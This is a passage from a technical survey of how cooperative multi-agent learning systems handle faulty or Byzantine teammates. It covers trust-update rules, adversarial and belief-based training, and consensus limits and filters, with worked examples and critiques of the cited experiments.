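Here δ is 1 if the other vehicle's latest act helped the observer achieve its goal and 0 if it didn't, and α sets how much the latest act counts. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies the same kind of update to language models that negotiate with one another. After an episode, each model grades the other parties from 0 to 1. The evidence could also be whether the observer predicted the peer's action correctly, which Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues (2024) used to choose a communication partner in *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

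The vehicles start with a trust of 0.5, α is 0.6, and a vehicle cooperates if its trust is at least 0.4. Three good acts by the other vehicle raise trust to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. Three bad acts then lower it to 0.39, 0.15 and 0.06, so the vehicle stops cooperating after the first bad act.

With these settings, trust is always at least 0.6 after a good act and below 0.4 after a bad one. The latest act alone therefore determines whether trust is above the threshold, however long the history. Earlier acts affect only how strongly the vehicle cooperates when it does cooperate.

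### Quick reactions or forgiveness

A rule that reacts quickly to a broken teammate also reacts quickly to an accident. The table compares five rules, each with a threshold of 0.4 and starting after ten good acts. The last column shows how many good acts a repaired peer needs to get back to 0.4 after 20 bad acts in a row.

| Rule | Trust after ten good acts | Trust after one accident | Bad acts in a row before trust is below 0.4 | Good acts needed to recover |
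|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.92 | 0.85 | 16 | 3 |
| Beta with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 7 | 4 |
| Exponential, α = 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3 | 2 |
| Exponential, α = 0.6 | 1.00 | just under 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, α = 0.1 after good acts and 0.3 after bad ones | 0.83 | 0.58 | 3 | 5 |

If a sound peer has accidents in 10% of its acts, a vehicle with Pan and colleagues' settings will distrust it 10% of the time. With an α of 0.3, the vehicle distrusts a peer in good standing only after three failures in a row. If accidents are independent, the chance that three given acts are all accidents is one in a thousand. However, a peer that really has broken can do harm twice more before the vehicle stops relying on it.

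The choice of rule also depends on how long the agents interact. Vehicles at a merge meet briefly and a mistake can cause a crash, so it makes sense for them to act on the latest evidence. Robots that work together all day can overlook an occasional slip, because constantly dropping good partners would do more harm.

The rule in the last row of the table treats good and bad acts differently, using rates from *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test games in which trust falls three times as fast as it rises. That collection also keeps a separate, slower score for reputation, so an agent can react to a recent failure without losing the long record. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, likewise give good and bad outcomes separate weights, in games where agents compete for resources. The table shows that the asymmetric rule drops a bad peer as quickly as the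 rule with an α of 0.3, but takes longer to accept it again. This helps against a peer that behaves well just long enough to be trusted again, but it also keeps out a repaired peer for longer.

All these figures hold only if the observer keeps seeing what the peer does. If it breaks off contact when trust falls, it gets no new evidence and the score stops changing, so the peer can't regain trust even under a lenient formula. Vehicles on a road don't have this problem, because they can still observe a driver they don't trust.

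### Trust in highway merging

In Trust-MARL, trust changes what a vehicle is trying to achieve as well as how it treats its neighbours. Each vehicle's training reward is

reward = (1 − λ) · own reward + λ · neighbours' rewards

where a vehicle's own reward is higher for keeping a safe distance, driving smoothly and staying close to the desired speed. The neighbours' rewards are averaged, with more weight on the neighbours the vehicle trusts more. The factor λ is zero when trust is 0.4 or less and rises to one at full trust, so a vehicle that has just been cut off stops caring about the other driver's progress. Whereas RLTC uses reward to learn trust, Trust-MARL uses a fixed formula for trust and lets it shape the reward.

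Pan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation of a ten-kilometre highway with two lanes and an on-ramp. The automated vehicles shared the road with simulated human drivers, who followed fixed rules. With 900 vehicles an hour, all of them automated, the results were as follows:

| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed merging rules | 5.2% |
| Learning without explicit cooperation | 4% |
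| Trust and game theory without learning | 3.2% |
| Trust-MARL | 2.5% |

Compared with the fixed rules, Trust-MARL also cut the average travel time from 780 to 700 seconds and almost halved jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes. In another test, the share of automated vehicles suddenly dropped, for example from 70% to 30%. Traffic flow recovered to 90% of its earlier level in 410 seconds with Trust-MARL, 610 with trust but no learning, and 820 with learning but no explicit cooperation.

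It is less clear how much of this is due to trust, because the methods differ in several ways at once. Pan and colleagues removed components to find out what each contributed, but they report the results inconsistently. They list reductions in collisions, travel time and jerk relative to fixed rules. The full system has the smallest reductions, at 1.2%, 3.8% and 7.4%, compared with 1.5%, 4.9% and 9.8% for the same system without trust. If these figures are reductions, trust made the system worse, yet Pan and colleagues describe the full system as the best and treat the 1.2% as its collision rate. The training curves are better evidence. They show that Trust-MARL earned more reward than the learning algorithm it extends, although it adds more to that algorithm than the trust score.

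The experiment also provides little evidence about teammates that exploit trust deliberately. The simulated humans were unpredictable to the automated vehicles, but none tried to exploit the trust score, and Pan and colleagues leave deceptive vehicles to future work. With their settings, a single helpful act would win back cooperation.

### Learning how to use the evidence

A natural next step is to combine the two approaches by adding a running record of each peer's behaviour to the agent's state and using reward to train it how to respond. An RLTC agent could then learn to switch off any neighbour with a bad record, regardless of that neighbour's position, and learn its own threshold for doing so.

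In *Learning Structured Trust Policies from Uncertainty, Advisor Signals, and Agreement*, a student project at Stanford, Ancone and Chen trained an agent that has to work out how reliable its adviser is. The agent learned to judge this during the task, but they credit extra rewards designed for the purpose, not the task's ordinary reward. They also had to force the agent to explore. An agent that ignores its adviser earns the same reward whether the advice was good or bad, so it can't learn about the adviser from its reward until it takes the advice again.

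## Can a team be trained in advance for a teammate that turns bad?

An agent learns how to treat a bad teammate only by working with one, and if this first happens during a real task, the agent's mistakes can do damage. Designers can instead put a bad teammate into the simulation where the team trains. They must then decide how it should behave, and many methods search for the most harmful teammate and train the team against it.

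### Training against the worst teammate

In worst-case training, an adversary controls one member of the team and learns to make the team's reward as low as possible, while the other agents learn to make it as high as possible. If π is the sound agents' policy, π̂ is the adversary's and V is the team's expected total reward, the goal is

max_π min_π̂ V(π, π̂)

Whenever the adversary finds a weakness, the other agents have a reason to fix it. Training against an adversary has worked well in games where one player's gain is another's loss, but in cooperative games it can fail in two ways. Both can happen in a small game where an agent and its partner each go left or right and earn a point if they match. The partner can also quit, in which case they lose a point.

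| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary in the partner's place will quit every time. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so neither of its actions has an advantage and it learns nothing from a policy gradient. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a similar game to explain this failure in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They call it self-sabotage because the adversary acts against the reward it would earn as a member of the team.

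The other failure is excessive caution, which appears even if the partner can't quit. An adversary that knows the agent's probabilities, but not its next move, will choose whichever direction the agent is less likely to take. The agent's best protection is to go left or right with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0.5 per round. But if sound partners always go left, an agent that always goes left earns 1 per round with them. Compared with always going left, random play earns half a point less per round with a sound partner and half a point more with an adversary, so it is better only if more than half of partners are adversaries.

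An earlier method, M3DDPG, is cautious in this way, because it trains each agent as if all the others were shifting towards the most harmful joint action. Li and colleagues found that in fully cooperative tasks, agents trained with M3DDPG could not settle on a policy if the shifts were large, so they had to use the largest shift that still allowed full cooperation. These agents were still easy to mislead in StarCraft, as were agents trained with the ordinary method that M3DDPG extends. In one battle, a bad marine moved down the map and drew two others after it, leaving a single marine to face three enemies.

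### Ruling out sabotage

Lauffer and colleagues prevent self-sabotage by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy its partner could have. In the matching game, going left is the best response to a partner who goes left, and going right is the best response to one who goes right. Quitting is not the best response to any policy, so the adversary can only mismatch, and the agent learns to mix left and right equally.

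It is hard to impose this constraint directly on a neural network, so their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), adds another learner called a manipulator. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary plays the game with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much reward as it can there.
2. The algorithm pairs the updated adversary with the agent in training and records how well that agent does.
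3. It adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's next lesson will make it a worse partner for the agent.
4. The agent learns to do better with the adversary.

If the agent usually goes left, the manipulator goes right. The adversary learns to go right too, so it fails to match the agent. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to quit, because quitting never earns it more. After training, the designers discard the manipulator.

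In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, Lauffer and colleagues compared RPG with adversarial diversity, an older method of producing varied strategies. Adversarial diversity rewards agents for doing well with their own partners and badly with others. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with unfamiliar ones. The second score was low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish, not because they had learned incompatible ways of cooking. RPG agents scored 240 with both kinds of partner.

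RPG also exposed a real weakness in an agent trained by playing with copies of itself. It scored 240 with a copy but only 4.6 with an RPG-trained adversary. The agent's strategy relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. So a competent teammate with a different habit can lower the score almost as much as a saboteur.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) restricts the adversary differently. The adversary can steer a generative model of cooperative partners but can't change the model's parameters, so it can look for difficult partners but can't create saboteurs. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures self-sabotage directly by adding a boundary to a simple game. An episode ends if an agent crosses the boundary, so the share of episodes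 that end early with an unfamiliar partner shows how often agents sabotage the game. The paper's training method produced less sabotage than two earlier methods.

Ruling out sabotage ignores part of the threat to a team that may contain a Byzantine agent. In a game where two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.16 against one kind of rational adversary, and the best agent trained with RPG scored 0.84. But every agent scored zero against an adversary that never collected coins. No training could have helped, because the game needs both players to take part. RPG prepares an agent for competent but incompatible partners, whereas a hijacked robot may well act to make the team fail.

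Larger teams can sometimes learn from training with a saboteur. They fail to learn only if the saboteur can make the reward equally low whatever the others do. In the StarCraft task of Li and colleagues, four marines fight three enemy marines, so three of the team can still win even if the fourth works against them.

### Acting on a belief about who is bad

Li and colleagues address excessive caution by letting agents decide during play how careful to be. In each training episode, either one agent or none is secretly chosen at random to be bad. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game because the players don't know each other's types and act on their beliefs about them.

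Let θ stand for which agent, if any, is bad. A plan fixed before play maximises the reward averaged over how likely each case was at the start:

max_π Σ_θ p(θ) · min_π̂ V_θ(π, π̂)

A plan that responds to beliefs replaces p(θ) with p(θ | h), the probability of each case given the history h the agent has seen.

The matching game, without the option to quit, shows why this helps. Li and colleagues trained their agents with no bad member in half of the episodes and one bad member, chosen at random, in the other half. In a team of two, a sound agent should therefore start by assuming a one in three chance that its partner is bad. Suppose that sound partners always go left and that the two agents play 100 rounds.

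| Agent's plan | Points with a sound partner | Points with an adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Go left or right at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Go left until the first mismatch, then go at random | 100 | 49.5 | 83.2 |

The plan in the last row loses one round to an adversary and nothing with a sound partner. An adversary can't do better by hiding at first, because the team earns a point in each round that the adversary acts like a sound partner. In a task with a few decisive moments, an adversary might do better by hiding until one of them arrives.

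If sound partners sometimes make errors, one mismatch doesn't prove that a partner is bad. Trusting a bad partner loses half a point per round here, as does distrusting a sound one, so the agent should switch once it thinks its partner is more likely to be bad than sound.

Li and colleagues prove that, given enough time, the plan based on beliefs does at least as well as the fixed one against a worst-case adversary, whichever agent is bad. The proof relies on the agents eventually working out who is bad, but doesn't establish how long that will take. It also assumes that the same agent stays bad for the whole episode and that beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly, though in practice a neural network estimates them.

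The method came close to the highest reward possible under attack, which was 1.0 in the food-gathering task and 20 in StarCraft. Without an attack, it scored about as well as MAPPO, the standard algorithm it extends. Under attack in StarCraft, its agents still concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, and damaged marines still fell back while a healthy one shielded them. Agents trained with other methods lost these skills.

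However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of beliefs. In the settings Li and colleagues list, the network that estimates beliefs has memory, but the network that chooses actions doesn't. The version without beliefs therefore had no memory, so some of the gain may come from remembering the episode. An agent with memory could learn a rule such as "left until the first mismatch" without estimating who is bad.

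The tests also provide little evidence about physical obstruction. In the food-gathering task, the researchers turned off collisions because an adversary could have blocked the other agents and caused a permanent deadlock. StarCraft's rules kept the bad marine from attacking its own side. The agents learned to avoid being misled by a bad teammate, but unlike the pistons, they didn't have to get past one.

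### Making agents less reactive

If any combination of members might turn bad, a team of ten has 1,023 combinations to prepare for. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) presents a method, MIR3, that trains without any adversary. The team practises with sound members only, and each step's reward becomes

r − λ · I(h; a)

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, and λ sets the price of each nat. A failing teammate affects the others through what they see, so agents that react less to what they see are harder to lead astray. The agents can still react to useful information if it earns them more than the penalty costs. The exact mutual information is too hard to calculate, so the method penalises an estimated upper bound on it.

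On six StarCraft tasks with one trained attacker, MIR3 did better than methods trained against adversaries. The researchers suggest that those methods spread their training over so many cases that the adversaries they train against stay weak. They also had ten small robots try to gather in an arena two metres square while some of the robots worked against the group. MIR3's agents earned 14.29% more reward than the best rival method's.

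The penalty on using histories, λ, has to be set carefully. In one StarCraft task, values up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and even slightly improved its ordinary play. Above that, the agents could hardly use their histories, and performance collapsed both with and without an attacker.

MIR3 comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, its objective is a lower bound on the team's ordinary reward plus its reward under attack. This bound can hold even when the team earns nothing under attack, as the matching game shows. An agent that always goes left has zero mutual information with its history and earns 100 points with a sound partner, so the bound is 100. With an adversary it earns nothing, but the two rewards still add up to 100. Ignoring what a partner does prevents the partner from steering the agent, but it doesn't help if the task requires the partner's cooperation.

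The penalty also works against the approach of Li and colleagues. An agent can identify a bad teammate only from its history, and must then act differently. The rule "left until the first mismatch" depends on history, so MIR3 would penalise it. If the agent trained only with sound partners, the rule would bring no reward to offset that penalty. MIR3's paper acknowledges that worst-case training may do better when there are only a few possible threats.

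InfoPG takes the opposite approach to MIR3. Its agents base their actions on their neighbours' intentions, and the method is meant to strengthen that dependence. This should help if neighbours know things the agent can't see and are either reliable or already bad during training, as Piston 2 was from the start. MIR3 is better suited to a team whose members are all reliable during training but may fail later, in a task where the useful actions depend little on what the others do. If the agents need close coordination, MIR3's penalty either removes too much of it or has to be so low that it gives little protection.

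### Preparing for a partner that changes a little

A worst-case adversary may do anything, which is why it produces so much caution. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, keep the adversary close to the partner's actual behaviour. Each agent maximises

min_p [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, q) ]

Here x is the agent's policy, q is the partner's actual policy, p is the policy of an imagined adversary in the partner's place, and U is the agent's expected payoff. The KL divergence penalizes the adversary for departing from q. If τ is close to zero, the adversary hardly departs from q, and if τ is very large, the method becomes ordinary worst-case training.

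Qu and colleagues use this to discourage free-riding, in which an agent leaves the work to its partner. In one example, two players each decide whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. Working gets the agent 0.6 for certain, but not working gets it 0.9 on average, so the agent free-rides. With τ = 5, the imagined partner works only 6% of the time and free-riding is worth 0.45, including the KL term, so the agent prefers to work. Because a free-rider depends heavily on its partner, discouraging free-riding also reduces the damage if the partner stops working.

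They prove two results, which they call "free-lunch" theorems. The first applies to two-player symmetric games with a finite number of actions, and measures free-riding by the difference between the two players' average costs, δ. Free-riding above any given δ disappears once τ is large enough, and the required τ grows in proportion to 1/δ². The second applies to games in which the shared reward is a quadratic function of the sum of the players' contributions. In these games, more risk aversion always increases the shared reward, as long as τ stays in the range where the calculation has a finite answer.

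Each player's effort also lowers its own payoff, so a higher shared reward doesn't always leave the players better off. In one example, two robots pushing an object need a total force of 1. Each robot's payoff is reduced by half the square of the shortfall and half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each pushes with a force of 1/3 and gets a payoff of about −0.111, leaving out the effect of random variation. More risk aversion raises the force towards 1/2. The payoff rises to −0.100 at a force of 0.4, but falls to about −0.125 close to 1/2, which is worse than without risk aversion.

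Qu and colleagues tested their algorithm, SRPO, on more complex tasks that the theorems don't cover. They compared it with IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns separately. In a version of Overcooked where movement had a cost, IPPO always produced a free-rider. Two free-riders from different teams did badly together because each waited for the other. SRPO produced no free-riders and earned more reward than IPPO with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Tag, where two agents chase a third, SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO in the training conditions but better with unfamiliar partners and against a new runner.

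They also trained pairs of language models to debate school mathematics problems for three rounds, counting an answer as correct only if both models got it right. When a model trained with a small partner was paired with a larger one trained separately, SRPO raised joint accuracy in all six combinations, from 0.711 to 0.848 in the best case and from 0.605 to 0.622 in the one with the smallest relative gain. The trained models also gave more correct answers themselves when paired with an untrained model, for example 67.1% instead of 58.7%.

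These partners were unfamiliar or weak, but none was trying to do harm. The formula suggests that SRPO would be less useful against a partner that was, because it prepares an agent mainly for a partner that does more of what it already sometimes does. If the partner never takes a certain action during training, the KL penalty for imagining that action is infinite, so the agent doesn't prepare for it. If the partner takes the action once in a thousand steps, the adversary's penalty for imagining that the partner always takes it is 6.9/τ, or 0.69 points at τ = 10.

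### Learning while a hidden attacker changes the actions

A team may also have to learn after a member has turned bad. Sun and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, using a model they call a Byzantine team decision process. A central policy plans an action for every agent. An unknown group of bad agents, the same in every episode, sees the plan and may replace its own planned actions. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are bad or what they did.

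The best defence depends on what the attackers can see. If they choose before seeing the current plan, the team may need to randomise, as in the matching game. If they see the plan first, randomising gives no extra protection, and Sun and Wang prove that the team can do as well as possible with a policy that picks a single action in each state at each step. In the matching game, an attacker that saw the agent's move could mismatch it every time, so the agent would score zero however it played.

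Sun and Wang measure how far the team's policies fall short of the best possible guarantee. Let v* be the highest reward that any policy can guarantee against the worst attack, W(π) the reward that policy π guarantees, and m the expected reward under the attack that the team really faces. The shortfall in an episode is

v* − W(π) = (v* − m) + (m − W(π))

The first part compares the team's actual results with the best guarantee. The team can't observe the second part, the response gap, which measures how much worse the attack could have been.

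A two-door example shows why the gap is unavoidable. In one game, the attacker can ruin only the reward behind door A, and in another, only the reward behind door B. If the attacker never attacks, the team always receives a reward of 1 in both games, so it can't find out which door is safe. In at least one of the games, the team will choose the vulnerable door at least half the time on average. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can avoid this, even if the team knows which agent is bad. An attacker that never attacks therefore leaves the team less prepared than one that always does as much damage as it can.

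Apart from the response gap, the total expected shortfall over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to

H² · S · √(A · K)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Earlier work implied a bound that was larger by a factor of √S. The algorithm achieves this without a prior over who is bad and without ever identifying the attackers, so a team can in principle learn to bypass a bad member that it can't name.

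The guarantee is far from practical use. With ten steps, ten states and two agents that have three actions each, the full formula with its constants limits the shortfall to less than the total reward available only after about 200 billion episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can solve a difficult optimisation problem in each episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that this can be done quickly. The number of joint actions is another obstacle, since ten agents with three actions each have 59,049.

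### What robustness costs when every teammate is sound

Most teams will have no bad member most of the time, so even a small loss of ordinary performance can outweigh a large gain under attack. If a robust method lowers the score by c points when every member is sound and raises it by s points when one is bad, it improves the average score only if the chance of a bad member is above c/(c + s). For example, a method that loses 1 point in the first case and gains 20 in the second improves the average if more than one episode in 21 has a bad member.

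The measured losses in ordinary performance are often small. The belief-based method roughly matched MAPPO without an attack, although this may be partly because Li and colleagues saved versions during training that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward. MIR3 also kept its ordinary performance at the right λ, and SRPO lost a little in Tag but gained in Overcooked.

These methods also take extra computing time. MIR3 added between 3% and 17% to the training time of the methods it extends. In the task where ten robots gather, one epoch of training took 0.63 seconds with MIR3 and between 1.57 and 2.82 seconds with methods that simulate adversaries. RPG adds more time because it must calculate how the manipulator affects the adversary's learning. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding RPG roughly tripled that time.

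A team may accept these drawbacks and still be unprepared for the failure that happens. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better also tended to be more robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Policies that coped with small errors in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received false observations.

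This seems to conflict with the earlier result of Li and colleagues, whose agents resisted false observations even though they had trained only against bad actions. They argued that false observations do harm only by changing what an agent does, so training against bad actions covers them too. The two experiments differ in their tasks and in the size of the disturbances, but the larger experiment is a reason to test each kind of failure separately.

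Teams may be able to gain some robustness without cooperating less well. By changing only the training settings, Li, Mao and colleagues improved cooperation by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78%, and recovery after a disturbance by 60.34%. The same settings also improved methods designed to be robust. Stopping training early and letting the critic learn faster helped consistently. Three common practices could make teams less robust: using one network for all agents, rescaling the critic's targets with PopArt, and averaging advantage estimates over several steps. The method based on beliefs used all three, so its published results may understate how well it can work.

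## How many bad teammates can a team tolerate, and when is there no way around them?

Robust training makes a team harder to harm, but it rarely guarantees that the team can withstand a specific number of bad members. Computer scientists have found exact limits for a simpler task, in which the agents only have to agree on something. These limits apply to Byzantine agents, so a team whose bad member is just clumsy may do much better.

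### Why three agents can't cope with one traitor

Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that a team of n agents, of which up to f may be Byzantine, can reach agreement if and only if n is greater than 3f and the network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network.

The limits apply to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. These messages arrive unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. But an agent can't prove to anyone else what messages it received.

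The smallest case is the earlier example of conflicting orders, in which one of three generals is a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander's order was to retreat.

1. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 may receive exactly the same messages, so he attacks in that case too.
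3. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever he hears "retreat" from the commander.
4. A treacherous commander can therefore send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, and the two loyal lieutenants will do different things.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of his three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

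The limit for larger teams follows from the case of three. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one, because each of them could play the parts of two. Since three can't, two traitors require at least seven generals. Lamport and colleagues also show that getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of each other is just as hard as getting them to agree on an exact time. Their method for larger teams repeats the relaying in layers, so the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, a single order takes about 3,600 messages.

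The connectivity condition requires at least 2f + 1 separate routes between any two agents, so that f traitors can corrupt only a minority of them. Four agents in a ring satisfy n > 3f for one traitor, but agents on opposite sides have only two routes between them. If the two routes deliver different messages, the receiver can't tell which is true.

The five pistons in the fraudulent-agent experiment exchanged messages along a row, so their connectivity was 1, and no method could guarantee agreement among them if even one was Byzantine. They could still move the ball because the task didn't require everyone to agree, and because piston 2 acted at random rather than choosing the most harmful actions.

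Unforgeable signatures remove much of the difficulty. If a commander signs two different orders and the lieutenants exchange them, both lieutenants can see that the commander is a traitor and follow the same default order. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, loyal lieutenants can obey the same order no matter how many traitors there are. But if the agents then vote on what each of them has seen, the traitors must still be a minority for the vote to be reliable. This is consistent with the figure of 2f + 1 agents that Pease, Shostak and Lamport give for signed messages in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

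### Filtering values without knowing who is bad

Agents often have to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a direction of travel. Usually, each agent repeatedly averages its number with its neighbours' numbers. A single agent that never changes its number can then make all the others converge to that number.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simple defence. At each step, an agent compares its neighbours' values with its own. It discards the f highest of the values above its own and the f lowest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than f values on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

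Suppose four honest agents hold 10, 12, 14 and 20, a bad agent always reports 100, everyone hears everyone else, and f is 1.

| Agent's own value | Values it hears | Values it discards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 20, 100 | 100 | 14 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |

If this continues, the four settle on 15.3. With plain averaging, they would reach 31.2 after one step and eventually approach 100. The agents never work out who is bad. Three of them also discard the honest report of 10, so the result is above the honest average of 14.

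LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest agents' values always stay within the range where they started. This guarantee is useful for sensors that measure the same thing, because any value in a narrow range is a reasonable estimate. It is less useful when the range is wide. In a simulation with 14 agents, the best-connected one turned bad. It could not push the others out of their starting range, which it could do under plain averaging, but it could still choose where in that range they ended up.

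The filter also shows why telling different agents different lies does so much damage. Suppose two honest agents hold 10 and 20, and a third agent is bad. If the bad agent must report the same value to both, say 100, the agent at 10 discards the 100 and moves towards 20, and the two come to agree. But if it can report 0 to the agent at 10 and 100 to the agent at 20, each honest agent discards both the lie and the other's honest value, so neither ever moves. A liar may be unable to do this where agents broadcast by radio or watch each other.

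LeBlanc and colleagues give the exact condition the network must meet when bad agents send everyone the same value. For any two groups of agents with no member in common, either every member of one group must have at least f + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least f + 1 agents across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. At least one of these f + 1 agents is honest, and it receives too many outside values to discard them all, so its value will move towards those of the rest of the team.

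High connectivity doesn't guarantee that agents using the filter will agree. In one example, eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent hears from everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. With f = 2, this network meets both classical limits, since it has more than 3f = 6 agents and its connectivity of 5 is more than 2f = 4. Yet if one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, each agent discards the two values from the other group and no agent changes its value, even though none of them is bad. The classical methods avoid this because their agents relay messages and know something about the network's layout, whereas the filter uses only what the neighbours report.

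The three-by-three grid on which Fung and colleagues tested learned trust also fails the condition, even for one bad agent, because each agent in the left column has only one neighbour outside that column. According to LeBlanc and colleagues, nobody has an efficient way to check whether an arbitrary large network meets the condition, but it is easy to grow one that does. A network that meets the condition will still meet it after a new agent joins, if the new agent listens to at least 2f + 1 existing members.

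Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong, as Lamport and colleagues warned. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the theorem about the filter by computer and found imprecise wording in its statement and several missing steps in its proof.

### Adding evidence that a liar can't control

The classical methods and the filter both judge agents by the content of their messages, but physical robots can have other evidence. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each message comes with a noisy trust value between 0 and 1. A value above 1/2 suggests that the sender is honest, and one below 1/2 suggests that it isn't.

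The agents first collect trust values for a while without changing their own numbers. They then start averaging, using only the neighbours their evidence so far favours, and keep updating that evidence. Suppose each trust value has a 70% chance of correctly indicating whether a neighbour is trustworthy, and an agent goes by the majority. It misjudges a given neighbour 30% of the time after one observation, 7.8% after 11 and 2.6% after 21.

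With enough observations, every honest agent eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly. Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest agents then reach agreement even if the bad agents number more than half the network's connectivity, beyond the classical limit. Bad agents can still shift the result before the others exclude them, but this effect shrinks exponentially as the initial waiting period gets longer. The team therefore has to trade off an early start against accuracy.

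A team's tolerance for bad teammates depends on its trust values being right on average. One source of these values is the pattern of directions from which a radio signal arrives. If one robot pretends to be several, their signals will have suspiciously similar patterns. This evidence would not expose a robot that uses its own identity and lies about what it sees. Cameras could help expose that lie if an honest teammate can see the same scene.

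The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) describes similar results for other problems. In one of them, agents with noisy trust values find the best solution for the honest members as a whole. A few members known to be honest can also help. Koutsoukos (2017) gives an example of a network where filtering fails but a variant of it succeeds once the agents know that one particular member is trustworthy.

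### Certifying an action

An agent often needs to choose a good action from its teammates' messages, whether or not anyone else chooses the same one. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). During training, the agent sees only k randomly chosen messages at each step, so it learns to act on a small sample. After training, it runs the same policy on every possible sample of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers.

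The guarantee comes from counting how many samples contain no corrupted message. The table shows the share of these samples for an agent that receives nine messages.

| Corrupted messages | Samples of one | Samples of two | Samples of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% | 12% |

If more than half the samples are clean, meaning they contain no corrupted messages, the median action must lie between the lowest and highest actions that clean samples recommend, whatever the corrupted messages contain. With samples of one message, this condition always holds if fewer than half the messages are corrupted. Larger samples give the agent more information for each decision but tolerate fewer corrupted messages. If a task requires an agent to combine facts from three teammates, samples of one message are safe but not very useful,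 because none of them contains all the facts.

A vote between separate actions needs more than a majority of clean samples. If 58% of samples are clean, with 30% recommending left and 28% recommending right, the other 42% can decide the result. The method works well only if honest messages overlap enough to suggest the same action, as did the message filter of Mitchell and colleagues. Two agents may still choose different actions, since a liar can send them different messages.

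### When only some of the team must agree

Many tasks need several agents to act together but not the whole team. For example, three robots may be enough to lift a box, while two that try may be damaged. In *IBGP*, Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024) call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. A team has n honest agents and t attackers, and the task succeeds only if at least k honest agents cooperate, so either k or more of them should act or none should. If all the honest agents see an opportunity, at least k must take it.

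A single round of messages isn't enough to ensure that honest agents act together. Suppose there are five honest agents and one attacker, and a hunt needs three agents to succeed. Three honest agents see the prey and announce it, and each will hunt if it counts at least four announcements, including its own. The attacker announces the prey to two of them but not to the third, so only those two hunt, and they fail. Raising the threshold to five leads to the same problem when four honest agents see the prey.

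Mao and colleagues use several rounds and hide which is the last. In each round, an agent stays in only if it counts at least k + t announcements, and once it drops out, it can't return. In the last round, the remaining agents hunt if they count at least k.

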